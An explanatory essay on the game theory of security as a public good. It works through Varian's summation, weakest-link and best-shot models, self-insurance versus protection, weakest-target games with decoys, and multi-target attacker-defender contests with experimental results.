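The second equilibrium exists only if agent 1 gains more by relying on agent 2's effort than by doing the work alone, according to Jhih-Hua Jhang-Li's lecture slides on Varian's paper from 2006. In the example, agent 2 must value the system at about 3.03 or more. At a value of 3, agent 2 would supply so little effort that agent 1 would rather do the work alone.

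Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, find the same problem when groups compete for a prize and only the best effort in each group counts. They use the term "perverse equilibria" for outcomes in which the member who values the prize most stays idle while a teammate does the work. In earlier models, including Varian's, the member who values success most does the work. In one case of their own model, two groups compete and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. One member of each group does the work, and these two value the prize equally. A teammate who values it up to 2.9 times as much can still do best by staying idle.

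There may also be equilibria in which nobody knows who will act. Suppose two agents both value the system at 10, and each chooses an effort at random. Extra effort beyond x helps an agent only if the other's effort is no more than x, so its value per unit is 10e^(−x) multiplied by the chance of that. An agent is willing to choose at random only if this value equals the unit cost of 1 throughout the range of possible efforts. The chance must therefore be e^x/10, which rises from 10 per cent at zero effort to 100 per cent at 2.30.

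Each agent thus does nothing 10 per cent of the time, and both do nothing 1 per cent of the time. Average reliability is 0.81, compared with 0.90 when one agent is clearly responsible. With ten agents who all behave this way, the average falls to 0.70. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the “best shot”*, show more generally that increasing the number of active contributors in such equilibria lowers individual efforts and the level of the public good.

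*The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information* (Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan, 2013) compares the best-shot problem to the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's action is enough and everyone hopes someone else will act. Assigning two employees to the same check can cause a similar problem. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because people free ride.

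### Fines, damages and negligence

A law can make agents take account of the harm that a failure does to others. Under summation, Varian recommends that the agent with the lowest cost of effort pay a fine equal to the other agents' losses if the system fails. In the example the costs are equal, so the fine can fall on agent 1. Agent 1 then loses 10 from a failure and pays a fine of 4, so it chooses effort as if the system were worth 14. It therefore makes the planner's choice of 2.64 units, which gives a reliability of 0.93.

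The formula in the workshop version of Varian's paper has the wrong sign. It gives agent 1's payoff as v₁P + v₂(1 − P) − c₁x₁, which adds the fine when the system fails. Agent 1 would then be rewarded for failure and would supply only ln 6, or 1.79 units. The correct payoff subtracts the fine:

v₁P − v₂(1 − P) − c₁x₁

Maximising this gives (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁, the condition Varian states next, so the error does not affect the conclusion. The formula for negligence contains the same error.

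The law could instead require agent 1 to pay the 4 to agent 2 as damages. Agent 2 would then receive 4 whether or not the system worked, so it would make no effort. That does no harm under summation, since agent 2 should make no effort anyway. But Varian warns that people may seek to be injured if the payments are too large, and that each failure could bring many plaintiffs who all want the maximum.

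Who receives the payment after a failure matters more under best shot. Suppose agent 2 is supplying 1.39 units and agent 1 is idle. If agent 1 must pay a fine of 4 to the state after a failure, staying idle gives it an expected payoff of 7.50 − 1 = 6.50, while taking over and supplying 2.64 units gives 6.36. Agent 1 therefore stays idle, and reliability remains at 0.75. If agent 1 must pay agent 2 instead, agent 2 has no reason to work, so the equilibrium in which agent 2 does the work disappears and agent 1 has to act.

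In law, the "least-cost avoider" is the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply. Citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, Varian says that putting all the liability on this party is right only in rather special circumstances, such as summation. Under the weakest-link rule, one careful agent cannot make up for a careless one, so both need a reason to make an effort.

Making each agent compensate the other for every failure does not solve this, as Jhang-Li's slides show. Each agent receives full compensation for their own loss and pays for the other's, so agent 1 acts as if the system were worth 4 and agent 2 acts as if it were worth 10. This swaps their incentives, so agent 1 is now the reluctant one, and reliability in the example is still at most 0.75.

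Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of due care and only an agent who falls below it pays for the other's loss. If the standard is the planner's choice, x* = ln 7, or 1.95 units each, and agent 2 meets it, agent 1 gains nothing by exceeding it. Below the standard, agent 1's payoff rises with effort at the rate (v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁) − c₁. This rate equals c₂ at the standard, because the planner chose x* so that (v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂. The rate is even higher at lower efforts, where P′ is larger, so agent 1 raises effort to the standard. The same argument applies to agent 2.

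Varian notes that the weakest-link rule allows many other equilibria, and values the standard partly because both agents then know which level to expect. In the example, however, each agent does best by meeting the standard even if the other does not. Complying costs 1.95, while any level below the standard costs agent 1 at least 2.39 and agent 2 at least 3.37 in effort and expected damages. A penalty for falling short can therefore correct the shortfall in effort and also remove the agents' need to trust each other.

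To find the figure of 1.95, the court must know both agents' values and costs, as well as how effort affects reliability. *Scarcity of User Information and the Link Between Computer Security and Reliability* describes a further difficulty with software when users can't tell whether a program failed because of an attack or an ordinary fault, and manufacturers' security follows the weakest-link rule. A standard of care based only on security or only on reliability is then inefficient, because the right standard depends on the manufacturer's characteristics in both.

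### When one agent moves first

So far the agents have chosen at the same time. If agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 can see the choice, agent 1 can supply nothing. Under summation, agent 2 then supplies 1.39 units, and agent 1's payoff is 7.50 instead of 6.70. Reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.75. If agent 2 moves first and supplies nothing, agent 1 responds with 2.30 units and reliability stays at 0.90.

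These are the same two outcomes as under best shot with simultaneous choices. With summation and simultaneous choices, agent 1 cannot credibly stay idle, because adding to agent 2's effort is always worthwhile. Moving first lets agent 1 make an irreversible choice. Varian concludes that moving in sequence never makes the summation system more reliable, and that the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio should go first.

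The agents might arrive at that order themselves. Varian shows in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* that when agents bid for the right to move first, the one who values the good least wins. In the example, moving first instead of second is worth 0.80 to agent 1 and 1.99 to agent 2, so agent 2 bids more and reliability remains at 0.90.

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested the theory with pairs of people. In one version of the experiment, pairs contributed less in total when they moved in sequence, as predicted. But people divided the work more evenly than the theory predicts, and first movers did not get the predicted advantage.

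Under the weakest-link rule, moving in sequence helps by removing the lower equilibria, which leaves a reliability of 0.75. Agent 1 moves first and chooses an effort of 1.39, knowing that agent 2 will match any effort up to that level. Choosing less would give up a better outcome, and choosing more would waste effort. Agent 2 would also choose 1.39 if it moved first.

A binding promise could have a similar effect without anyone going first. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies players who commit in advance to a rule for responding to the others' choices. In weakest-link games, the rule that stands out is to match the lowest contribution among the other players. A player who can commit to this rule no longer has to risk contributing more than the rest.

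### One attacker and one defender

Varian's paper ends with a short model in which someone is trying to make the system fail. The defender supplies effort x at a cost of c per unit and values a working system at v. The attacker supplies effort y at a cost of d per unit and gains w if the system fails. The probability that the system works depends on net effort, x − y, so the payoffs are

Defender: vP(x − y) − cx

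Attacker: w[1 − P(x − y)] − dy

Each side also has a maximum effort. Varian compares the two sides' cost-benefit ratios, c/v and d/w. If the defender's is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the attacker's is lower, the defender must make the maximum effort, and the attacker does enough to keep the defender at that maximum.

The first prediction may not hold in the example. Suppose the defender values the system at 10, the attacker gains 4 from a failure, and each unit of effort costs either side 1. The model predicts that the defender supplies 2.30 units and the attacker none, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of failure and gives the attacker an expected 0.40. An attack of 1 unit is not worthwhile, since it raises the chance of failure only to 27 per cent and adds 0.69 to the attacker's expected gain. But an attack of 2.30 units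 reduces net effort to zero. If the system always fails at that point, the attacker gets 4 − 2.30 = 1.70, which is more than the 0.40 expected from not attacking.

Varian's method misses this because it considers only small changes in effort. Each unit of the defender's effort adds less protection than the last, while each unit of the attacker's effort removes more. The point where the benefit of a little more attacking equals its cost is therefore the attacker's worst choice, and the best choice is either no attack or a very large one. In this example, the prediction that the attacker gives up is correct only if the attacker cannot supply more than about 1.6 units of effort.

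The second prediction fails for the defender. Suppose the values are exchanged, so that the defender values the system at 4 and the attacker gains 10, and the defender can supply at most 3. Under Varian's formula, the defender supplies 3 and the attacker 0.70, for a net effort of 2.30. At that point, a little more protection is worth 0.40 per unit to the defender but costs 1, so the defender would cut back.

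With no limits on effort, the first example has no equilibrium in which both sides choose fixed amounts. If the attacker does nothing, the defender supplies 2.30. The attacker then matches this, and the defender's best reply is 4.61. Attacking a defence that strong isn't worth the effort, so the attacker stops, and the defender goes back to 2.30. Each side gains by being hard to predict, so an equilibrium would have to involve random choices.

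The model also has only one target, but real attackers can often choose where to strike. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes a weakest-link system with several vulnerabilities in which both sides randomise. The defender draws an amount at random and spends that amount on each vulnerability, while the attacker picks one at random and spends everything there. With ten vulnerabilities, the defender does only as well as if there were one vulnerability and the attacker's budget were ten times larger.

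## Backups, insurance and the attacker who picks the least protected

Each of Varian's agents decides only how much effort to put into keeping a system working. A computer user can also prepare for a failure, for example by backing up important files. *Secure or Insure?*, a 2008 conference paper by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, adds this second choice to the model and extends the model from two agents to any number.

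Protection, such as a firewall, makes a successful attack less likely, while self-insurance, such as a backup, reduces the loss without making an attack less likely to succeed. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew this distinction in 1972. A user who self-insures with backups buys storage and spends time making copies in advance, then recovers the files after a loss instead of receiving money from an insurance company. Some measures, such as disconnecting a computer from the network, do both.

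One user's firewall may keep a worm from reaching everyone else, but a backup restores only its owner's files. This makes protection a public good and self-insurance a private good.

### The payoff

Each of N identical players has the expected payoff

U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

M is the money the player starts with, p is the probability that an attack arrives, and L is the loss if it succeeds against a player with no self-insurance. The player chooses a protection level e and a self-insurance level s, both between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. The aggregation rule combines every player's e into H, the shared level of protection. An attack that arrives succeeds with probability 1 − H and then costs the player L(1 − s). The attacker makes no choices in this model, so p stays the same whatever the players do.

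Suppose p is 0.2 and L is 100, so a player in a completely unprotected network expects to lose pL = 20. Let full protection cost 2 and full self-insurance cost 5. Nobody buys both in full, because a player who has insured against the whole loss gains nothing from protection.

### Five players and fifty

Under summation, Grossklags and colleagues define H as the average of the players' protection levels. One player's full protection raises H by 1/N and saves that player pL/N, so it is worth buying only if pL/N is greater than its cost, b. With five players, it saves 4 and costs 2. With fifty, it saves only 0.40, so nobody protects. Instead, all fifty buy self-insurance for 5 each, although they would pay only 2 each if they all protected. If self-insurance cost more than 20, they would do nothing.

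Even the group of five may fail to protect itself. If all five protect, each pays 2 and nobody gains by changing. But if all five self-insure, a player who alone switched to protection would pay 2 and still expect to lose 16, so this is also an equilibrium. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, a longer working paper by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), derives the tipping point between the two. A player prefers protection if the others' protection levels add up to more than N − 1 − N(c − b)/pL, which is 3.25 out of a possible 4 here. Universal self-insurance stops being an equilibrium only if c exceeds b + pL(N − 1)/N, which is 18 in this example.

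The effect of group size depends on whether total effort is divided by N, the number of members. In Varian's version of summation, a unit of effort adds as much protection in a large group as in a small one, so adding members does no harm. Averaging suits one of the examples in *Secure or Insure?*, a file-sharing network that an attacker wants to slow down, because one machine in fifty supplies only a small part of the speed. Averaging suits a team of software testers less well, since a bug that one tester finds no longer threatens anyone.

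Under the weakest-link rule, H is the lowest protection level, so nobody gains by protecting more than the others. If everyone protects at level x, each player's expected cost is 20 − 18x, compared with 5 for self-insurance. Any common protection level from (pL − c)/(pL − b), which is 0.83, up to 1 is therefore an equilibrium. Everyone self-insuring is also an equilibrium. The range is the same for five players as for fifty, but the larger group needs far more trust, as in the coordination experiments.

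In the example, full protection beats self-insurance only if there is a less than 15 per cent chance that at least one of the others drops protection entirely. If they decide independently, each one's chance of dropping it must be below 4 per cent in the group of five and below 0.33 per cent in the group of fifty. Grossklags and colleagues write that "the slightest rumor" of a defection is enough to make everyone self-insure. This is true for very large networks but overstated for small ones.

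Cheap backups make shared protection more fragile, because a player who doubts the others can rely on backups instead of protecting. Without backups, a player who didn't protect would face an expected loss of 20, so players would keep protecting even if each of the others had up to a 44 per cent chance of defecting in the group of five, or 4.6 per cent in the group of fifty. But backups also limit the cost of a breakdown in trust to 5 per player.

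One unwilling member can still end the cooperation, as in Brooks's example of the two neighbours, and having a cheap backup is another reason to be unwilling. *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, allows players to differ in their costs and losses. If one of the fifty players can self-insure for 1 instead of 5, that player will never pay 2 for protection. The other forty-nine then buy self-insurance for 5.

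### A pilot experiment with seven players

The same researchers, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, tested the weakest-link game on people in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*. They ran two games with two players and one with three, all recruited from a student pool at the University of California, Berkeley. Each game had 150 rounds of five seconds. The players moved two sliders, one for protection and one for self-insurance, which cost the same. An attack came in about one round in three. The players were told whether an attack had come and whether it had succeeded, but not how many others were playing or that the lowest protection level counted.

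None of the three games settled at a predicted equilibrium. In one pair, a player rarely went more than a few rounds without changing the sliders, often moving both at once. The other pair reached high protection and suffered few successful attacks after round 50, but kept paying for a lot of self-insurance they hardly needed. In the group of three, two players came close to insuring without protecting. One of them briefly tried the reverse around round 65, suffered a successful attack and went back. The third never adapted to the others' low protection.

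Three games are far too few to show how group size matters, and the researchers present them as preparation for a larger study. The result is also hard to compare with the earlier coordination experiments, because those players knew the rule, while these had to discover the game as they played, with random attacks obscuring the effect of each change. Protection and self-insurance also cost the same (b = c), which makes the threshold (pL − c)/(pL − b) equal to 1. In theory, protection can then last only if everybody protects completely, and even then it pays no better than self-insurance.

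### Can one player protect everybody?

Under the best-shot rule, H is the highest protection level. *Secure or Insure?* claims that this game has no equilibrium with protection. Every player wants to start protecting when nobody does and to stop when everybody does, so players who all react to the previous round at the same time would switch back and forth forever.

That argument shows only that identical players cannot all make the same definite choice. As in Varian's model, one player can protect everyone while the rest pay nothing and lose nothing. The protector pays 2 instead of paying 5 for self-insurance or expecting to lose 20. This arrangement is a Nash equilibrium whenever protection costs less than both self-insurance and the expected loss. There are N such equilibria, one for each possible protector, and each has the lowest possible total cost.

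Hota and Sundaram (2015), in *Interdependent Security Games on Networks under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, prove a more general result for identical players who benefit only from their own protection and that of their direct neighbours. In equilibrium, no two players who invest in protection are neighbours, and every other player has at least one neighbour who invests. A ring of five players therefore has exactly two who invest, and a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else has exactly one.

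In their paper on players with different costs, Grossklags and colleagues accept that one player can protect while the other free rides, but they say that identical players miss this outcome because they move simultaneously. Their objection is about reaching the equilibrium, and it is a fair one. They show that if players start from random protection levels and then react to one another, the chance of ending with a single protector falls towards zero as the group grows.

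If players cannot agree on who will protect, each may again decide at random. In the example, the chance that nobody protects is then 5.6 per cent with five players and 9.5 per cent with fifty. With fifty players, the total expected cost, including possible losses, is 100, although one player could have protected them all for 2.

### The weakest target

Under the weakest-link rule, an attacker who gets past the least protected player harms everybody. Many attackers don't need to harm everybody. Someone who wants machines for sending spam can take whichever are easiest to capture and ignore the rest. Grossklags and colleagues call this the weakest-target game. In its basic form, the attacker always succeeds against the player with the lowest protection, or against all who tie for lowest, and leaves everyone else unharmed.

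When the attacker picks the least protected player, a careless neighbour keeps the attacker away from you, whereas in a weakest-link network that neighbour would put you in danger. Your own protection sends the attacker to somebody else, so each player wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one.

As a result, the game has no equilibrium in which players make definite choices. Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues (2011), in *Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents*, prove this by going through every possibility:

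- If nobody has any protection, the attacker can harm them all. A player who buys a protection level of 0.01 for 0.02 escapes.
- If everybody has the same positive level, they still tie for lowest, so the protection is wasted. Any of them can save money by dropping it.
- If the levels differ, a player above the lowest is paying for more than is needed. Someone at 0.6 when the lowest is 0.2 can cut back to 0.4 and remain safe.

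With identical players there is an equilibrium in random choices. Let q be the probability that a player buys self-insurance and no protection. A player with only a trace of protection is the lowest if none of the other N − 1 has chosen zero, which has probability (1 − q)^(N − 1). For players to be willing to choose either option, the expected loss pL(1 − q)^(N − 1) must equal the cost of self-insurance, c. This gives

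q = 1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N − 1))

In the example, q is 29 per cent with five players and 2.8 per cent with fifty. Johnson and colleagues' solution also gives a 62 per cent chance of full protection with five players and a 96 per cent chance with fifty. Protection therefore increases with the size of the network, the opposite of what happens under summation.

All this protection leaves the group no better off. Every option that the players use has an expected cost of 5, which is what each would pay for self-insurance with no protection. With fifty players, there is a 14 per cent chance that all of them protect fully, tie for the lowest level of protection and are all exposed to the next attack.

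When players differ, there may be no equilibrium, even if they can choose at random. One of Johnson and colleagues' results covers a two-player version of the example in which one player can self-insure for 1 while the other still pays 5. Neither player can then form a stable prediction of what the other will do.

### Decoys

To minimize total cost, a planner would leave one player, the decoy, unprotected but fully self-insured. The others would buy just enough protection to rank above the decoy. The group then pays slightly more than 5 in total, whether it has five members or fifty. One decoy is best because a second would cost another 5 and draw no attacks that the first could not. If the players differ, Johnson and colleagues choose as the decoy the one who can bear an attack most cheaply, either by self-insuring or by accepting the loss.

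The table compares the expected cost to the whole group, including losses, with the lowest cost a planner could achieve. The best-shot row assumes the players have settled on one protector.

| Rule | Five players: equilibrium | Five players: lowest cost | Fifty players: equilibrium | Fifty players: lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 10 or 25 | 10 | 250 | 100 |
| Weakest link | 10 to 25 | 10 | 100 to 250 | 100 |
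| Best shot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weakest target | 25 | just over 5 | 250 | just over 5 |

Nobody would agree to be the decoy without compensation, since a few pennies' worth of protection would send the attacker elsewhere. In the group of fifty, the other forty-nine could cover the decoy's costs by paying about 0.10 each. They could also set up a honeypot, a computer that is designed to attract attackers and holds little of value. It has no owner who wants to escape the attack, and its operators can watch what the attackers do and get early warning of new methods.

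The case for a decoy is weaker if protection can stop the attacker. In a second version of the game, an attack on the least protected player succeeds with probability 1 − e, so full protection by everybody prevents all harm. Full protection is an equilibrium if it costs each player no more than self-insurance, but a planner would choose it only if protecting everybody costs less than insuring one decoy (Nb < c). In the example, insuring a decoy costs 5, while protecting everybody costs 4 with two players, 10 with five and 100 with fifty. The equilibrium also breaks down if self-insurance costs even one player less than protection. That player will stop protecting, and the others will then reduce their protection to just above that player's level.

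Both versions assume that the attacker will accept any victim. A thief who wants one company's designs will not settle for a neighbour's machine that does not hold them, however easy it is to enter, so the company cannot rely on its neighbours' carelessness to keep it safe.

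## Contests in which one successful breach is enough

A company that a thief has targeted must guard every route to its designs. If the designs are on several servers, the company must decide how to divide its security spending among them when the thief can choose where to attack.

Economists treat this as a game between one defender and one attacker. The defender gets a prize V if it holds all n targets, and the attacker gets a prize W if it wins at least one. Both decide at the same time how much to spend on each target, and neither gets any of the money back. If the defender holds target i with probability pᵢ, and the outcomes at different targets are independent, the expected payoffs are

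Defender: V × p₁p₂…pₙ − the defender's total spending

Attacker: W × (1 − p₁p₂…pₙ) − the attacker's total spending

The main example below comes from an experiment in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018). It has four targets, a prize of 200 for the defender and a prize of 40 for the attacker.

### Lottery and auction contests

The model still needs a contest success function, which turns the two sides' spending at a target into each side's chance of winning it. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, compare lottery and auction contests. In a lottery contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending at the target, so if the defender spends x and the attacker spends y, the defender holds the target with probability x/(x + y). In an auction contest, the higher spender wins for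 certain, and in this model the defender wins ties.

The lottery and auction contests are both cases of a more general formula, in which the defender's chance of holding the target is x^r/(x^r + y^r). The larger r is, the less luck matters. A defender who outspends the attacker by five to one holds the target 83 per cent of the time when r is 1, as in the lottery contest, and 96 per cent of the time when r is 2. As r grows without limit, the higher spender's chance of winning approaches certainty, as in the auction contest. In a contest over a single target, every value of r above 2 gives the same expected payoffs as the auction, so the auction contest is less extreme than it looks.

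A safe door that either withstands a drill or doesn't is close to an auction contest, while a patrol that may or may not come across an intruder is closer to a lottery. A sensible attacker acts differently in each type of contest.

### Lottery contests: attack everywhere

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, solved the game for lottery contests. Suppose the defender spends x on every target and the attacker spends y on every target, so that each target holds with probability p = x/(x + y). Each side adds spending until one more unit at a target is worth exactly what it costs. That unit affects the result only if the defender holds the other n − 1 targets, which has probability p^(n − 1). The two conditions are therefore

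Defender: V × p^(n − 1) × y/(x + y)² = 1

Attacker: W × p^(n − 1) × x/(x + y)² = 1

Dividing one by the other gives x/y = V/W, so the two sides spend in proportion to their prizes and p = V/(V + W). Substituting this back gives the amounts:

x = W × p^(n + 1)

y = (W²/V) × p^(n + 1)

With a prize of 200 for the defender and 40 for the attacker, the defender spends about 16.1 on each of the four targets, five times the attacker's 3.2. The defender holds any given target with probability p = 5/6, or about 83 per cent, but holds all four only 48 per cent of the time. The attacker therefore wins about 52 per cent of the time.

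The attacker needs to breach only one target but attacks all of them, because each extra unit of spending on a target raises the chance of a breach there by less than the one before. Putting the attacker's total spending of 12.9 on one target would lower the chance of winning from 52 to 44 per cent. The best single-target attack, with spending of 9.3, has an expected payoff of 5.4, compared with 7.8 for attacking every target.

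Multiplying out the defender's payoff gives p^(n + 1) × [V − (n − 1)W]. The term in brackets falls by W with each added target and reaches zero when V equals (n − 1)W. The table shows the effect of adding targets, with the prizes still at 200 and 40.

| Targets | Defender fights | Defender's spending per target when it fights | Attacker's spending per target | Chance of a breach | Defender's expected payoff |
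|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | 27.8 | 5.6 | 17% | 138.9 |
| 2 | always | 23.1 | 4.6 | 31% | 92.6 |
| 4 | always | 16.1 | 3.2 | 52% | 32.2 |
| 6 | always | 11.2 | 2.2 | 67% | 0 |
| 10 | 56% of the time | 7.0 | 0.8 | 81% | 0 |

With more than six targets, the defender sometimes surrenders, spending nothing on any target and losing. In general, once V is below (n − 1)W, the defender fights with probability V/[(n − 1)W]. When it fights, it spends V × (n − 1)^n/n^(n + 1) on every target. The attacker always spends 1/(n − 1) times that amount on each target.

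The defender surrenders just often enough to keep the attacker's spending at a level where fighting and surrendering are both worth zero to the defender. Always fighting would not be stable, because the attacker would then spend so much that the defender lost money by fighting. Always surrendering would not be stable either, because the attacker would then spend almost nothing and the defender could hold every target cheaply. Few organisations would make this choice at random, but the probability of surrender can also describe the share of similar companies, facing similar attackers, that don't protect themselves. In that case, the companies that protect themselves and those that don't do equally well.

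Clark and Konrad find that enough targets make defence not worthwhile even when the defender has a local advantage, though any fixed advantage raises the number of targets required. Suppose each unit the defender spends counts double. This has the same effect on behaviour as doubling its prize to 400, so its payoff reaches zero at eleven targets instead of six.

### Auction contests: attack one target at random

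In an auction contest, as in Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, neither side should choose predictably. Kovenock and Roberson show that both sides must randomise, and that in every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one target.

In one equilibrium of the four-target example, the defender picks an amount between 0 and 40 at random, with all amounts equally likely, and spends that full amount on each target. An attacker who spends 30 then wins with probability 30/40. Because the prize is worth 40, the attacker's expected winnings are 30, equal to the amount spent. The same is true of any attack up to 40, so the attacker expects no net gain from any of them and is willing to choose among them at random.

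The attacker's choices must in turn make the defender willing to vary its cover. One more unit on all four targets costs the defender 4. Since the prize is 200, the extra unit is worth 4 if it has a 2 per cent chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise succeed. The attacker's force must therefore have a 2 per cent chance of falling in each one-unit range between 0 and 40, such as 10 to 11, which makes the total chance of an attack 80 per cent. The attacker picks one of the four targets at random when it attacks, and does nothing the other 20 per cent of the time. Half of the attacks succeed, so the chance of a breach is 40 per cent. The defender's expected payoff is V − nW, or 40.

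If the attacker's prize is 80, attacks range only from 0 to 50, because the probabilities reach 100 per cent at 50 and would add up to an impossible 160 per cent at 80. The attacker always attacks. An attack of 50 is certain to win and leaves a profit of 30, so every smaller attack must also leave an expected profit of 30. An attack of almost nothing therefore needs a 37.5 per cent chance of winning, and it wins only if the targets have no cover at all. The defender therefore surrenders 37.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of a breach is 69 per cent. With auction contests, surrender starts once V is below nW, slightly sooner than with lottery contests.

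#### Why a second attack is wasted

Suppose the attacker is competing for a prize of 40 and spends 30 on one target and 20 on another. The defender has spent the same random amount on both, so whenever 20 is enough to win, 30 is too. The smaller attack therefore costs the attacker 20 and never changes the result.

The defender can match cover in this way without spending more, because its total spending depends on the average amount at each target, and it can coordinate the draws across targets without changing those averages. Perfect coordination isn't essential, and Kovenock and Roberson describe another equilibrium in which the defender draws separately for each target. In the example, the second attack would then raise the chance of a breach from 75 to 87.5 per cent, which is worth 5 to the attacker but still costs 20.

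Kovenock and colleagues point out that an attacker with the resources for more attacks might still attack rarely and in one place, because one success is enough and the defender's cover is unpredictable. This result offers an alternative to the common explanation that periods of heavy terrorism are infrequent because terrorists lack the resources to attack everything all the time.

### Networks with some redundancy

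Kovenock and Roberson's result also covers systems in which some parts have backups. Each group of m interchangeable targets, of which the defender needs only one, counts as 1/m of an ordinary target. The system's exposure, E, is the sum of these fractions plus the number of targets without backups, and it replaces n. The defender's expected payoff is V − EW, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose one of the four servers gets a backup that the attacker would have to defeat separately. Exposure falls from 4 to 3.5, and the defender's payoff rises from 40 to 60. The defender guards only one of the pair, chosen at random, and the attacker has to attack both because it doesn't know which one is guarded. An attacker with a prize of 40 will spend no more than 20 on each, so the defender never needs to spend more than 20 on the one it guards. A second backup for the same server would add only 6.7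 to the payoff, because exposure would fall only from 3.5 to about 3.33.

The sixteen-target network described earlier, with six weakest-link targets and two groups of five interchangeable targets, has an exposure of 6 + 1/5 + 1/5, or 6.4. With prizes of 200 and 40, the six weakest-link targets attract 94 per cent of the attacks, and the ten interchangeable targets together attract only 6 per cent. An exposure of 6.4 is still high enough, with these prizes, that the defender surrenders 22 per cent of the time.

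In another paper, on networks that fail when disconnected, Kovenock and Roberson find the same pattern. The attacker randomly picks one minimal set of nodes whose loss would disconnect the network and attacks only that set, so an attack can involve several targets.

### The experiment

Kovenock and colleagues tested both predictions on 96 students at Purdue University. Half played lottery contests and half played auction contests. Each student played 20 rounds with an attacker's prize of 40 and 20 with a prize of 80, switching between attack and defence halfway through each set. The defender's prize was always 200. The computer formed new pairs every round, and the instructions referred to participants and boxes, without mentioning attack or defence.

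In the table, each cell gives the predicted percentage and then the observed one.

| Contest and attacker's prize | Attacks on exactly one target | Attacks on all four targets | Defender covers all four | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 0 / 44 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 92 | 52 / 51 |
| Lottery, 80 | 0 / 46 | 100 / 32 | 83 / 84 | 74 / 68 |
| Auction, 40 | 80 / 61 | 0 / 6 | 100 / 87 | 40 / 33 |
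| Auction, 80 | 100 / 70 | 0 / 12 | 63 / 62 | 69 / 68 |

Defenders behaved much as the theory predicts, at least in whether they covered every target. In auction contests with the higher prize for the attacker, they left all four targets undefended in 30 per cent of rounds, close to the predicted 37.5 per cent.

Attackers did not behave as predicted in the lottery contests. They should have attacked all four targets every time, but they were more likely to attack just one. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that the students followed a rule of thumb, concentrating on only as many targets as they needed to win. In the auction contests, attackers attacked at most one target in 89 per cent of rounds with the lower prize and 81 per cent with the higher, close to the prediction. The lottery results weaken this evidence, because attackers in the auctions may have been following the same rule of thumb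 without working out why it was right there.

It is less clear how much attackers lost by spreading their attacks across targets. Kovenock and colleagues tested the attackers' choices against randomly drawn defences from the same rounds. Among attackers who spent no more than twice the expected equilibrium amount, single-target attacks earned 3.8 on average and four-target attacks earned 6.7 when the prize was 40. With a prize of 80, the figures were 23.4 and 29.5. The gap almost disappears when the heavier spenders are included, with averages of 2.8 and 3.1 for the lower prize and 23.1 and 22.8 for the higher. Many of these heavier spenders had attacked all four targets, so spreading out was more profitable only for attackers who could do it without spending heavily.

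Both sides also tended to spend too much. In lottery contests with the higher prize for the attacker, defenders spent an average of 19.3 per target instead of 13.1. They lost 14 a round, when they could have broken even by spending nothing.

### How much depends on the assumptions

#### Choosing at the same time

Kovenock and Roberson justify assuming simultaneous moves by citing cases such as border patrols and computer networks, where defenders can hide their defences or rearrange them faster than an attacker can react. A wall or a published security standard is different because the attacker can examine it before acting.

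Suppose the attacker in the auction contest sees the defences before acting. The prize is worth 40 to the attacker, so it will not attack if every target has cover of 40. That cover costs the defender 160 and leaves it with 40, the same as it expects when both sides move at once, but the chance of a breach falls from 40 per cent to zero. In the lottery contest, visible cover of 40 on every target also prevents an attack. The first unit of force would raise the attacker's chance of winning by 1/40, a gain worth no more than the unit costs, and later units would add less. The defender again gets 40, compared with the 32 it expects when both sides move at once.

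When the attacker's prize is 80, visibility hurts the defender. Deterrence in the auction contest would take 320, more than the defender's prize, and the attacker can see and beat anything less. The defender therefore gives up, and the chance of a breach rises from 69 per cent to 100 per cent. Secrecy is most useful to a defender when deterrence would take more than the prize is worth. Kovenock and Roberson also mention work by Powell on what visible defences reveal, since a defender would like to protect its most vulnerable targets without showing the attacker which ones they are.

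An attack may also come as a series of battles, as in the siege that Deck and Sheremeta (2012) study in *Fight or Flight?*. In theory, the defender either gives up at the start or has the same incentive to fight in every battle, while the attacker's assaults weaken over time. In their experiment, as in the theory, successful defence became less likely as the number of battles grew.

#### One attacker

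If several attackers share the benefit of a breach, they have a free-riding problem of their own. Chowdhury and Topolyan show this in a lottery contest between best-shot attackers and weakest-link defenders. In every equilibrium, only one attacker is active, while all the defenders make the same effort. If each attacker values success at 40 and each defender values safety at 200, then in the equilibrium they single out, the active attacker makes an effort of 5.6 and wins 17 per cent of the time, regardless of how many other attackers there are.

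Attackers who each want a ransom for themselves have no such reason to wait. If ten of them each have an independent 5 per cent chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent. The one-attacker model therefore describes a group with a common cause fairly well, but it can badly understate the danger from many rival attackers.

#### Independent luck

In Clark and Konrad's contest, adding targets makes a breach more likely because each target has its own random draw. Adding defenders in Chowdhury and Topolyan's contest does not, because a single draw decides the outcome for the whole group. A defender who is five times as strong as the attacker at every target wins any one draw 83 per cent of the time, but wins all four of four independent draws only 48 per cent of the time.

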